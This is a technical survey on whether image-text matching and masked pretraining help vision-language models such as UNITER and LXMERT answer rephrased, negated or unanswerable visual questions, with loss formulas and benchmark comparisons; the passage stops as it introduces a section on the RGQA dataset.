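# Whether image-text matching and masked pretraining make vision-language models robust to perturbed or invalid questions

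## The pretraining objectives and how a pretrained model becomes a question answerer

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes both an image and text as input. Depending on its training, it can judge whether the two match, write a caption, or answer a question. In visual question answering (VQA), the model is given a photograph and a question such as "What colour is the dog?" and must answer in words. VQA 2.0, a standard dataset for the task, contains 1.1 million questions about everyday photographs, with each question answered by ten people.

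Since 2019, developers have mostly built these models in two stages. In vision-language pretraining, the model trains on millions of images with accompanying text, usually captions, without labels for any particular task. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a task such as VQA. Pretraining requires objectives that need only the image-text pairs, and two kinds became standard in the models of 2019 to 2022. In image-text matching (ITM), the model classifies whether an image and a text belong together. In masked modelling, the model predicts hidden words or image regions from what remains.

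People word the same question in different ways, and sometimes they ask a question-answering system about an object that is not in the picture. In *Toward Unsupervised Realistic Visual Question Answering*, Zhang, Ho and Vasconcelos (2023) point to indoor robots and assistants for visually impaired people as cases where a confident answer to a question about a missing object is a safety hazard. Training on millions of examples to tell whether a text matches an image might help a model handle both kinds of question. Whether it does depends on what the objectives reward and on what happens to the model between pretraining and its first question.

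### How images and words enter the model

The models of this period are transformers, which work on a sequence of vectors. Each layer recomputes every vector as a weighted combination of the vectors in the sequence, with weights that depend on their content. Researchers first applied this operation, called attention, to sentences, with one vector for each word. In a multimodal transformer, some vectors stand for words and others for parts of an image.

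*UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical arrangement. A separate object detector draws boxes around things in the image and outputs a feature vector for each box. The model also uses each box's four edge coordinates, width, height and area. Learned layers convert the features and these location values into vectors of the same length, and UNITER adds the two. For the text, the model splits the sentence into words and word fragments and adds a vector for each one to a vector for its position. Both the image and the text need explicit positions because attention alone ignores order. The smaller UNITER model then passes the combined image and text sequence through 12 layers with 86 million parameters.

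The input sequence also includes one token that doesn't correspond to any word. The layers combine information from all image regions and words into this token's vector, and the vector's final value, $z$, serves as a summary of the image-text pair.

Other designs combine the two inputs at different points. Lu, Batra and colleagues (2019), in *ViLBERT*, kept separate streams for words and regions and let them exchange information only at certain layers, where each stream attends to the other's vectors. Tan and Bansal (2019), in *LXMERT*, used one encoder for 36 detected objects, another for the sentence and a third that joins them. Nie, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MLP Architectures for Vision-and-Language Modeling*, list two alternatives to detected boxes, a grid of features from a convolutional network and evenly cut patches of the image. In all these designs, the vector of a word can depend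 on the image, and the vector of a region on the text, before the model outputs anything.

### Masked words, masked regions and matched pairs

Chen and colleagues explain masking with a photograph of a man, a dog and a cat on a sofa and a caption describing the scene. The same photograph can illustrate all three objectives. Let $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_T)$ be the $T$ words of the caption, $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_K)$ the $K$ image regions and $\theta$ the trainable parameters of the model. Each of the three losses below is for a single image-text pair, and training lowers its average over all pairs.

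Masked language modelling (MLM) picks about 15% of the words at random. Let $M$ be the set of their positions. UNITER replaces 80% of the picked words with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% as they are. Write $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ for the caption that results. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{i\in M}\log P_\theta(w_i \mid \tilde{\mathbf{w}}, \mathbf{v}),$$

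where $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to the original word at position $i$. Suppose the mask falls on "dog". The remaining text, a man with his something and cat, leaves room for a wife or a son as well as a dog, and the image region settles the matter. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6, the loss on this word is $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$; at a probability of 0.05 it is about 3.0. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the model to draw on the image, but only where the text leaves a choice. For a masked "the" before "sofa", grammar is enough. Tan and Bansal suspected that a model initialised from BERT, a transformer pretrained on text alone, can do fairly well at this task without much connection to the image.

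Masked region modelling (MRM) reverses the roles. UNITER sets the feature vectors of about 15% of the regions to zero, and the model must recover them from the other regions and the full caption:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRM}} = \sum_{j\in B} d_\theta(v_j).$$

Here $B$ is the set of blanked regions, and $d_\theta(v_j)$ measures how far the model's prediction for region $j$ lies from the detector's output for it. Chen and colleagues tried three versions of $d_\theta$:

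- Feature regression uses $\lVert h_\theta(v_j) - r(v_j)\rVert_2^2$, the squared distance between the detector's original feature vector $r(v_j)$ and the model's reconstruction $h_\theta(v_j)$.
- Region classification uses $\mathrm{CE}(c(v_j), g_\theta(v_j))$. The model predicts a probability distribution $g_\theta(v_j)$ over object classes, and $c(v_j)$ puts all its weight on the class that the detector ranks highest. The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that class.
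- Classification with soft labels uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde c(v_j)\,\Vert\, g_\theta(v_j))$, where $\tilde c(v_j)$ is the detector's full distribution over classes. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k/q_k)$ is zero when the distributions $p$ and $q$ agree and grows as they part.

All of these targets come from the detector, not human annotators, so the model inherits the detector's mistakes. When the dog's region is blanked out, the model can infer the class from the word "dog" in the caption. UNITER masks either words or regions, never both at once, because the model could only guess if both the word and its region were missing. ViLBERT and LXMERT mask words and regions in the same pass, so a word and its matching region are sometimes hidden together.

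Image-text matching concerns the pair as a whole. Let $y = 1$ for a true pair and $y = 0$ for a mismatched one. An output layer, the matching head, turns the summary vector $z$ into a single number, and a sigmoid function squeezes that number into a score $s$ between 0 and 1. The loss is binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ITM}} = \begin{cases} -\log s & \text{if } y = 1,\\ -\log(1-s) & \text{if } y = 0. \end{cases}$$

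When the photograph is paired with its own caption, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11. The same score gives a loss of 2.3 if the caption comes from another picture, such as "two planes on a runway".

Mismatched pairs are easy to make. Chen and colleagues replace the image or the text with one chosen at random from another pair. Tan and Bansal swap the sentence half the time. Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, take the wrong text from another image in the same training batch. These pairs, called random negatives, tend to be wrong in almost every word. The runway caption, for example, mentions no man, dog, cat or sofa. The model can label the pair correctly from any one of these discrepancies, and the loss never requires it to identify which word is wrong.

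During pretraining, UNITER draws one of the objectives for each batch, while LXMERT adds up their losses with equal weights. UNITER also has a word-region alignment objective, which reduces how far the word vectors must move to match the region vectors, so that "dog" ends up near the region showing the dog. UNITER's pretraining data is about 9.6 million image-text pairs, in which the text is captions and other descriptions.

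### Contrastive pretraining

Contrastive pretraining uses matched and mismatched pairs as well, but it differs from ITM in both architecture and loss. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that exchange no information. Each outputs one vector. For a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, let $a_i$ be the vector of image $i$ and $b_j$ the vector of text $j$. Their cosine similarity is

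$$S_{ij} = \frac{a_i \cdot b_j}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert b_j\rVert}.$$

The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal of an $N \times N$ table of similarities, and the other $N^2 - N$ entries are mismatches. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) spells out the loss for a single image, and *Generative Models* (2026) adds the average over both directions, from images to texts and from texts to images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)} + \log\frac{\exp(S_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(S_{ji}/\tau)}\right].$$

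The temperature $\tau > 0$ is a learned number that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count.

This loss trains the model to rank captions, placing the photograph of the man and his pets closer to its own caption than to the other $N-1$ captions in the batch. Adding the same constant to every $S_{ij}$ would not change the loss, since the constant cancels in each fraction, so the loss sets no level above which a pair counts as a match. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no verdict from CLIP therefore has to choose a threshold. ITM pushes the score of each pair separately towards 1 or 0, which makes 0.5 a natural dividing line.

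The other difference is that a joint transformer processes the image and text together, so it can relate the word "dog" to a particular image region before it computes a matching score. CLIP encodes the image and caption separately and compares them only through a single number computed from the two finished vectors. Joint processing takes more computation, because scoring every combination in a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs requires $N^2$ passes through the joint model but only $N$ through each of CLIP's encoders. The loss and architecture can also be chosen independently. For example, Hendricks and colleagues trained joint transformers on a contrastive version of ITM, in which the matching score replaces the scaled similarity.

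### From the matching head to the answer head

A model pretrained only with MLM, MRM and ITM can predict masked words and image regions and score how well an image and a text match, but it has no output for answers. ViLBERT and UNITER add one in much the same way.

The developers first fix a list of possible answers. Both models use 3,129 answers, which for UNITER are the most frequent in the dataset. Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers*, used a list of 1,000 answers on an older version of the VQA data and dropped every question whose answer was not on it. That cut their question-answer pairs from 368,487 to 318,827.

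An answer head then replaces the matching head, and the question replaces the caption as the text input. In ViLBERT, the matching head is a single linear layer whose input is the element-by-element product of two summary vectors, one for the image and one for the text. The answer head is a small two-layer network that takes the same product as input. UNITER likewise adds a new small network that takes $z$ as input.

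For each answer $k$ on a list of $A$ answers, the head outputs a probability $p_k$ that does not have to compete with the others. The target $t_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well answer $k$ agrees with the ten human responses, so that "brown" might get a full score and "tan" a partial one. The loss for one question is binary cross-entropy over the whole list:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{A}\big[\,t_k\log p_k + (1-t_k)\log(1-p_k)\,\big].$$

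Fine-tuning updates the entire network, not just the new head, and runs for up to 20 passes through the data in ViLBERT and four in LXMERT. At test time, the model returns the answer with the highest probability.

This procedure keeps the transformer's weights, and with them whatever the summary vector learned in pretraining about image-text agreement, but it discards the matching output. Tasks closer to pretraining can keep that output. Lu and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned the alignment score itself to retrieve images by caption. Question answering is less similar to pretraining. When Chen and colleagues ran a second round of pretraining on a dataset of questions about film scenes, they left out ITM because the text there "does not explicitly describe the image". The same is true of most questions, such as "What colour is the dog?", which can fit a photograph without describing it.

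VQA fine-tuning does not replace the lost output. The loss would allow a replacement, since a question with no right answer could have $t_k = 0$ for every $k$, and training on such questions would push all the probabilities down. But nearly all the questions in the standard training sets have answers, so the model gets little supervised training in signalling a mismatch. Even if it learned to lower every probability, picking the top answer would hide the mismatch. A model that gave "brown" a probability of 0.03 and every other answer less would still answer "brown". ViLBERT also rescales its scores at test time so that they add up to one, which cancels any uniform drop.

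LXMERT departs from this pattern because about a third of its 9.18 million pretraining sentences are questions, and its matching objective pairs images with wrong questions as well as wrong captions. Its matching head therefore learned to give mismatched questions a low score, though the mismatches were only random ones. Tan and Bansal also trained an answer head during pretraining to choose among 9,500 candidate answers, but they applied its loss only when the image and question matched. The two heads shared a network, but no training example tied a low matching score to low answer probabilities. Two years later, Nie and colleagues adopted the same combination of masked words, matching and question answering.

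### Image encoders attached to language models

Most current models work differently. A contrastively pretrained image encoder turns the picture into vectors, a connecting module passes these to a large language model, and the language model produces the answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. OpenFlamingo, one of the models in *The BLA Benchmark* (2023), is an early example. Its CLIP-like image encoder and its language model both stay frozen, meaning that training leaves their weights alone, and attention layers between them give the language model access to the image features. The objective is next-token prediction:

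$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}, \mathbf{q}, \mathbf{v}),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the target text, $\mathbf{q}$ is any text that comes before it, such as a question, and $\mathbf{v}$ now stands for the image features.

This loss has no term that labels an image-text pair as matched or mismatched. The contrastive objective shaped the image encoder, but these models usually omit CLIP's text encoder, and without it they can't compute CLIP's similarity score. However, they are no longer limited to a fixed list of answers. They can output "There is no horse in the picture", and next-token prediction will make such answers more probable if the training data contain similar ones. Whether a model abstains therefore depends on its training examples, whereas the older design had no output for abstention.

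*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) falls between the two designs. It connects a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model through the Q-Former, a transformer with 188 million parameters that uses 32 learned query vectors to extract information from the image. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents this combination of frozen parts and a trainable bridge as a template. The Q-Former trains in two stages. The first lasts 250,000 steps, leaves out the language model, and uses a contrastive loss, a caption-generation loss and ITM. For ITM, the queries and the text attend to each other, a linear classifier scores each of the 32 outputs, and the average is the matching score. Li and colleagues built the mismatched pairs from hard negatives, texts that nearly fit the image, instead of relying on random ones. The second stage lasts another 80,000 steps and uses only the language-modelling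 loss. A linear layer feeds the 32 output vectors to the language model, which produces an answer without using the matching score.

In this second stage the 32 vectors do not depend on the question, so any comparison between question and image has to happen inside the language model, which never trained on ITM. In *InstructBLIP*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2023) started from BLIP-2, fed the question or other instruction to the Q-Former as well, and fine-tuned the Q-Former on 13 datasets with the language-modelling loss. The Q-Former, which had earlier learned matching, thus processes question and image together again, but without the matching loss. One of their test-only datasets was VizWiz, which contains questions from visually impaired people. Zhang and colleagues report that 28% of its test pairs are unanswerable.

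### Rephrased, altered and unanswerable questions

A perturbed question is an edited version of an original question, and the edit may or may not change its meaning. An unanswerable, or invalid, question is one that cannot be answered from the image, whether or not it came from an edit. We can suppose that in the earlier photograph of the man and his pets, the dog is brown, the cat is black and both are on the sofa.

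| Kind of question | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | What colour is the dog on the sofa? | Brown |
| Rephrased, same meaning | The dog sitting on the sofa is which colour? | Brown |
| Changed meaning, still answerable | What colour is the cat on the sofa? | Black |
| Unanswerable, absent object | What colour is the horse on the sofa? | There is no horse |
| Unanswerable, wrong attribute | Which way is the white dog looking? | The dog is not white |
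| Unanswerable, wrong relation | What colour is the dog under the sofa? | The dog is on the sofa |
| Unanswerable, missing information | What is the dog's name? | The picture does not show it |

Questions with an absent object, a wrong attribute or a wrong relation have a false premise, meaning they assume something untrue of the image. The question about the dog's name assumes nothing false, but its answer is not in the image. An existence question such as "Is there a horse on the sofa?" mentions the same absent horse but can be answered "no". Zhang and colleagues therefore left existence questions out when they paired images with candidate unanswerable questions by similarity.

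Datasets exist for each kind. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (Li, Gan and Liu, 2020) assembles several, including VQA-Rephrasings, which has several wordings of the same question, and VQA-LOL, which combines questions logically, as in "Is there a dog and no cat on the sofa?". "Robustness" covers opposite demands here. A model that treated every change of wording as harmless would be perfect on rephrasings but fail on everything else in the table, while one that rejected every unfamiliar wording would refuse both the horse question and the harmless rephrasing.

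In theory, pretraining should help most with questions that have a false premise. ITM trains a model to give a low score to text that does not match the image, and "What colour is the horse on the sofa?" does not match a picture without a horse. A model trained this way should detect the mismatch and abstain, or at least answer with less confidence. MLM should also help, because a model that can predict "dog" from an image region should assign a low probability to "horse" in the same place. Zhang and colleagues followed this reasoning when they called it "surprising" that models with ITM in their pretraining accept unanswerable questions. The argument is weaker for rephrasings. The COCO dataset, a common source of pretraining captions, has five for each image, and ITM assigns all five the label 1, which could make a model less sensitive to wording.

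ITM pretraining would lead to abstention only if several conditions held. Training on random negatives would have to teach the model to detect one wrong noun or adjective in a text that otherwise fits the image. This ability would have to transfer from captions, which describe the image, to questions, which mostly do not. It would then have to persist through fine-tuning, where no loss term maintains it. Finally, the answer head would have to use it, although almost nothing in the fine-tuning data rewards that.

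## Rephrased and altered questions: UNITER on nine robustness tests

Pretraining's most favourable results on altered questions come from *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Vision-and-Language Pre-trained Models* (December 2020), in which Li and colleagues evaluated UNITER on nine existing tests. They fine-tuned it in the standard way, with nothing added for any particular test, and compared it with the best published method for each. UNITER-base, the smaller version of the model, beat the earlier method on five tests and fell behind on four.

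| Group | Test | What changes | UNITER-base | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | VQA-Rephrasings | People reword the question | 64.56 | 56.59 |
| Reasoning | VQA-LOL Compose | "And", "or" and "not" combine yes-or-no questions | 54.54 | 48.99 |
| | VQA-LOL Supplement | The same, with added questions about objects and captions | 50.00 | 50.54 |
| | VQA-Introspect | A reasoning question comes with simpler questions about what is visible | 56.80 | 47.42 |
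| | GQA | Software composes questions that need several steps | 59.99 | 63.17 |
| Image | IV-VQA | An irrelevant object disappears from the photograph | 8.47 (flips) | 7.53 (flips) |
| | CV-VQA | One of the objects to be counted disappears | 40.67 (flips) | 78.44 (flips) |
| Answers | VQA-CP v2 | The common answers differ between training and test | 46.93 | 69.52 |
| | GQA-OOD | Rare answers get separate scores | 53.43 | 50.80 |

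Most of the scores are percentages of correct answers. The VQA-Introspect score is the share of cases in which the model correctly answers both the reasoning question and its simpler companion. Flips are the percentage of edited photographs on which the model's answer changes when it should not, or stays the same when it should change, so lower is better. For the tests with rephrased questions, combined questions and edited photographs, Li and colleagues trained UNITER only on ordinary VQA questions, so its training did not include these alterations.

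### The same question in other words

Shah, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, built VQA-Rephrasings from 40,504 validation questions of VQA 2.0, one for each photograph. Annotators saw each question with its answer and wrote three rephrasings meant to have the same answer. In a second round, annotators flagged 1,320 of the 121,512 rephrasings as ungrammatical or changed in meaning, and these went back for rewriting. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019), in *Towards Causal VQA*, describe a model that answered "yes" to "Is it safe to turn left?" and "no" to "Can one safely turn left?".

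Average accuracy can hide this kind of inconsistency, so Shah and colleagues also defined a consensus score. Suppose a model correctly answers $m$ of the four wordings of a question, the original and its three rephrasings. The score is the share of all subsets of $k$ wordings in which every answer is right:

$$\mathrm{CS}(k) = \binom{m}{k}\Big/\binom{4}{k}.$$

With three right answers out of four, CS(1) is 0.75, CS(2) is 0.5, CS(3) is 0.25 and CS(4) is 0. An answer counts as right if its VQA accuracy is above zero, which is more lenient than the usual scoring.

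Li and colleagues report that UNITER-base scored 71.29% on CS(1) and 56.31% on CS(4) over the whole dataset, against 65.77% and 48.18% for the earlier method. Dividing CS(4) by CS(1) gives the share of a model's right answers that belong to questions it got right in all four wordings, which is 79% for UNITER and 73% for the earlier method. UNITER was more consistent as well as more accurate, but about a fifth of its right answers were to questions it got wrong in another wording.

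Li and colleagues credit the improvement to the variety of text in UNITER's pretraining. But UNITER also starts from the weights of BERT, which was pretrained on text alone. The earlier method had no such pretraining and reads the question with a recurrent network, an older design that processes words one after another. In 2020, *Can Pre-training help VQA with Lexical Variations?* by Jolly and Kapoor compared pretraining on text alone with pretraining on images and text. They trained three copies of LXMERT on the VQA 2.0 training questions, each from different starting weights.

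| Starting weights | Original wording | Rephrased | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.86 | 54.79 | 9.07 |
| BERT in the language encoder, the rest random | 64.86 | 58.21 | 6.65 |
| Full vision-language pretraining | 73.61 | 66.27 | 7.34 |

The last row has by far the best accuracy on rephrasings, but also on the original questions. Both kinds of pretraining reduced the accuracy lost when the wording changed, and BERT alone, which was pretrained without images, reduced it slightly more than vision-language pretraining did. The third copy did not build on the second, because Tan and Bansal had pretrained LXMERT from random weights.

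Jolly and Kapoor found the smallest drop in a model without any vision-language pretraining. They replaced the recurrent question encoder of an older attention network with Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give sentences of similar meaning similar vectors. Accuracy on the original questions fell slightly, from 63.13 to 62.50, while accuracy on rephrasings rose from 54.27 to 57.21, slightly above the best earlier method's 56.59. The average cosine similarity between a question's vector and those of its rephrasings was 0.60 with the recurrent encoder and 0.91 with Sentence-BERT, so Sentence-BERT gave the rest of the network nearly the same input for each wording.

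Two details of the data complicate the comparisons. Li and colleagues point out that LXMERT's pretraining used validation questions from VQA 2.0, the source of VQA-Rephrasings. Jolly and Kapoor kept those questions out of their own training, but the downloaded weights in the last row had been trained on them. This probably raised both scores in that row, especially the score on the original wordings, which would exaggerate the drop. UNITER's eight-point lead may also be slightly too large, because its score may include the original questions. Li and colleagues count 162,000 test questions, including the originals, while Jolly and Kapoor give 56.59 as the earlier method's accuracy on rephrasings alone. For their pretrained LXMERT, including the easier originals would add 1.8 points.

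In *Fine-tuning vs From Scratch*, Jensen and Plank (2022) compared the pretrained LXMERT with BAN, a 2018 attention network that they trained only on VQA 2.0. LXMERT led by 7.2 points on VQA-Rephrasings (68.64 against 61.43) and by 5.7 points on ordinary VQA questions (71.96 against 66.27), so most of its advantage on reworded questions also appeared on ordinary ones. They suggest that LXMERT's robustness to rewording could come from its pretraining on masked words or from its separate language encoder, and they leave measuring the effect of each to future work.

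### Questions with "and", "or" and "not"

*VQA-LOL* (Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) uses questions in which a small change of wording can reverse the answer. It starts from yes-no questions on which all the annotators agreed. For a photograph of a man in front of an open fridge, the answer to "Is there beer?" is "yes" and the answer to "Is the man wearing shoes?" is "no". The Compose set joins and negates such pairs, as in "Is there beer and is the man not wearing shoes?", to which the answer is "yes". LXMERT answered the two simple questions correctly but got "Is the man not wearing shoes?" wrong.

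The Supplement set adds questions that software generates from COCO's captions and object labels. Some name an absent object that resembles a present one, such as "Is there a wine-glass?" for a photograph with a bottle. Answering these questions takes a skill close to the one we might expect ITM to teach, since one noun determines whether the text fits the image.

Guessing gets about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so UNITER-base's 54.54 on Compose is only slightly better than guessing, and its 50.00 on Supplement is no better. The lead on Compose is not evidence that pretraining helps, because the earlier method is also a pretrained model, LXMERT with an extra attention module. In the experiments of Gokhale and colleagues, MCAN, which has no vision-language pretraining, scored 52.42 on Compose, above both that method (48.99) and plain LXMERT (50.79).

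Jensen and Plank also found this order. BAN beat LXMERT by 51.63 to 49.51 on Compose and by 52.39 to 46.61 on Supplement. The table breaks down their results by form of question to show where the errors occur. Its last column gives the score of a model that always answers "no", calculated from the answer distributions they report.

| Form of question in Compose | LXMERT | BAN | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
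| First question alone | 89.39 | 83.26 | 63.12 |
| Not the first | 24.19 | 23.18 | 36.88 |
| First and second | 81.65 | 77.99 | 84.46 |
| First or second | 35.96 | 50.99 | 41.59 |
| Not the first or not the second | 19.89 | 24.57 | 15.54 |

LXMERT has a clear lead on the plain questions. When the question contains "not", both models get about three in four wrong, far worse than guessing, which suggests that they often answer as if the word were missing. The 82% on "and" questions is less impressive when compared with the last column, because most of these questions have the answer "no" and both models favour "no". Jensen and Plank found this preference stronger in LXMERT, although "yes" and "no" were almost equally common in the training data. They also note that the negations were generated by software and that some are barely grammatical, such as "Are not trees visible?".

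The bias towards "no" makes scores on questions about absent objects hard to interpret. An example from Supplement is "Is he wearing a hat and is there a bowl?" for a photograph without a bowl. The right answer to such questions is always "no", and LXMERT scored 75.69, so it wrongly answered "yes" to 24% of them. When the second object was present, the right answer was "yes" for about half the questions, and LXMERT scored 80.72, so it must have answered "yes" to at least 30%. The object therefore made some difference to LXMERT's answers, but we cannot tell from these figures how much. For BAN, the same calculation does not show whether the object mattered at all.

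Robustness to rewording may even hurt a model here. Jolly and Kapoor found that Sentence-BERT's vectors for a full question and for its keywords alone had an average similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the recurrent encoder. An encoder that relies on keywords can ignore the difference between "Is it safe to turn left?" and "Can one safely turn left?". But "Is the man wearing shoes?" and "Is the man not wearing shoes?" have the same keywords and opposite answers. Captions give a model little practice with negation, since people usually describe what a photograph contains and seldom what it lacks. Recognizing the random mismatched pairs in ITM also seldom requires understanding negation.

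Supervised examples helped far more than pretraining. When Gokhale and colleagues included combined questions in LXMERT's fine-tuning data, its score on Compose rose from 50.79 to 85.03, while its score on ordinary VQA questions fell by about one point. They held the number of training questions constant, so the improvement came from the kind of question rather than the amount of data.

### Objects erased from the photograph

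The image tests edit the photograph and keep the question unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues used a neural network to erase objects and fill in the background. In IV-VQA, the erased object is mentioned in neither the question nor the answer, so the answer should stay the same. In CV-VQA, the question is about the number of objects, such as "How many dogs are there?", and one of those objects is erased, so the answer should fall by one.

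UNITER's largest lead was on CV-VQA, with 40.67% flips against 78.44% for SAAA, an attention network from 2017. The two figures may not use the same definition. Agarwal and colleagues count a flip whenever the second answer is not one less than the first, so a model that wrongly answers "three" both times has flipped. Li and colleagues, in their breakdown of the wrong answers, count only cases where the two answers differ. But both papers also report how often answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which are flips under either definition. These cases total 33.9% for UNITER and 57.0% for SAAA, which is still a large improvement.

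Li and colleagues suggest that UNITER had seen more diverse images and that masked region modelling kept it from overfitting to visual biases, but they tested neither explanation. A simpler possible explanation is that UNITER receives a separate vector for each object its detector finds, while SAAA uses a grid of image features that doesn't separate individual objects. Separate object vectors should make counting easier with or without pretraining.

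The IV-VQA results give little support to the explanation based on masked regions. If MRM made a model less dependent on irrelevant surroundings, UNITER should do well when an irrelevant object is removed from the image. But it flipped 8.47% of its answers, slightly more than SAAA, and Agarwal and colleagues had measured only 6.52% for SNMN, a network assembled from modules to suit each question. MRM trains a model to infer a hidden region from what surrounds it, so it could just as well increase the dependence on context.

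### When the common answers change

VQA-CP v2 redistributes the VQA 2.0 questions between training and test so that the common answers to each of 65 question types differ between the two sets. The questions and photographs themselves are unchanged. In ordinary VQA data, "tennis" is the most common answer to questions that start with "What sport", so a model can score well by learning to answer "tennis" with little use of the picture. A model that does this is less accurate if another sport is more common in the test set.

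UNITER-base scored 46.93 here, against 69.52 for the best earlier method, *MUTANT*, which also contains a pretrained model, LXMERT. Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), who also wrote VQA-LOL, gave LXMERT further training on about 679,000 altered examples. They removed objects from photographs, inverted colours, and negated, replaced or masked words in questions. For example, "Is the lady holding the baby?" became "Is the cat holding the baby?", with the answer "no". They also added loss terms, one of which ties the change in the model's answer to the change in the correct answer. They applied the same training to UpDn, the older attention network that Jolly and Kapoor also used, so their results separate the effect of this training from that of vision-language pretraining.

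| Model | VQA 2.0 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn, no vision-language pretraining | 63.48 | 39.74 |
| UpDn with MUTANT training | 62.56 | 61.72 |
| LXMERT, pretrained | 74.16 | 46.23 |
| LXMERT with MUTANT training | 70.24 | 69.52 |

LXMERT scores 6.5 points higher than UpDn on VQA-CP, while MUTANT training raises UpDn's score by 22 points. LXMERT also loses more than UpDn when the answers shift (28 points versus 24). On yes-or-no questions, LXMERT scores 42.84 and UpDn 42.27. LXMERT did poorly even though it had probably seen many of the test questions during pretraining, since VQA-CP only rearranges VQA 2.0 data.

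The switch from pretraining to fine-tuning may explain this. UNITER's new answer head learns which answers are likely from the fine-tuning data alone. If "tennis" is by far the most common answer there, predicting "tennis" lowers the loss, and nothing the model learned from captions corrects for the imbalance. The GQA-OOD results fit this explanation, since UNITER-base beat the earlier method by 3.1 points on questions with common answers and by 2.0 points on those with rare ones. Pretraining therefore helped slightly more when the answer was common.

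In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pretrained models on one set of visual questions and tested them on others. Accuracy fell, and they concluded that the models tend to learn to solve the benchmark rather than learn the skills the task requires. They also trained versions with and without multimodal pretraining, all starting from BERT's weights, which is a fairer comparison than UNITER against an older network. Pretraining on image-text pairs generally helped when the dataset changed, but on VQA-CP it brought little or no improvement to models that choose from a fixed list of answers.

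### What noise in the embeddings added

Li and colleagues also tried to make UNITER more robust without training it on any of the test alterations. Their method, MANGO, adds noise to the vectors of words and image regions during fine-tuning. A small second network, the generator $g_\phi$, turns random numbers $\alpha$ into noise $\delta = g_\phi(\alpha)$ of fixed length. The two networks train against each other:

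$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{VQA}}(\mathbf{v}+\delta, \mathbf{w}) + \beta\,\mathcal{R}(\theta,\phi)\big].$$

The first term is the usual answer loss with noise added to the image regions $\mathbf{v}$, and the same formula applies to noise on the words $\mathbf{w}$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, measures how much the noise changes the predicted answers. The generator is trained to produce the noise that most harms the predictions, while the model is trained to give the same answer with or without it. Li and colleagues also mask random image regions and insert mask symbols into the questions.

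MANGO improved UNITER-base on all nine tests. The largest gain was on VQA-LOL Supplement, from 50.00 to 56.49, and the other eight gains ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 points. Scores rose by 1.2 points on VQA-Rephrasings and 0.6 on VQA-CP, so training with noise does not replace training on rephrased questions or balanced answers.

Separate runs suggest that the gain on Supplement had little to do with logic. With noise on the text alone, the learned generator reached 52.95%, less than the 54.59% from ordinary random noise, and adding mask symbols raised its score to 56.54%. Questions in Supplement average 15 words, against six in the training data, and inserted masks make the training questions longer. UNITER may have struggled partly because it had never been fine-tuned on long questions. Its score with masks is still far below the 88% that Gokhale and colleagues reached on Supplement by training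 on combined questions.

### From UNITER's scores to its objectives

UNITER differs from the earlier methods in too many ways for its scores to measure the value of ITM or masking. Its pretraining data and its start from BERT's weights could each have raised the scores. Size also matters, since the 24-layer UNITER scored 67.64 on VQA-Rephrasings and 50.98 on VQA-CP, 3 and 4 points higher than the 12-layer version with the same objectives. Li and colleagues did not train a version without ITM or without masked modelling, so their explanations for UNITER's successes (varied text for the rephrasings and masked regions for the edited photographs) are hypotheses. For rephrasings, Jolly and Kapoor's results suggest that much of the consistency comes from text pretraining, which needs neither matched pairs nor masked regions.

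Newer models still lose accuracy when questions differ from their training data. Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025), in *FRAMES-VQA*, built a benchmark for comparing fine-tuning methods when the image, the question or both have shifted from the training data. In the supplement, they correlate the size of the shift with accuracy for six set-ups, one of them a pretrained model without fine-tuning. The correlations are between −0.55 and −0.66 for question shifts, and between −0.75 and −0.81 for joint shifts of image and question. They relate accuracy to distance from the training data and don't measure whether a model answers two wordings of the same question consistently.

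The questions in the nine tests of 2020 have answers, which also favours models that cannot abstain. Even when the question is about an absent wine glass, the correct answer is "no", which is on every answer list. A model could get full marks on all nine tests and still name a colour when asked about a horse that is not in the picture. MUTANT's training data include a rare exception, in which the subject of the question is masked out ("Is the [MASK] holding the baby?") and the target answer is "Can't say".

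## Unanswerable questions: nine models on the RGQA dataset

UNITER's nine tests contained only answerable questions. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models published between 2018 and 2022 on unanswerable questions. Most of these models were trained on image-text matching (ITM), but their confidence in an answer poorly predicted whether the question fitted the photograph.

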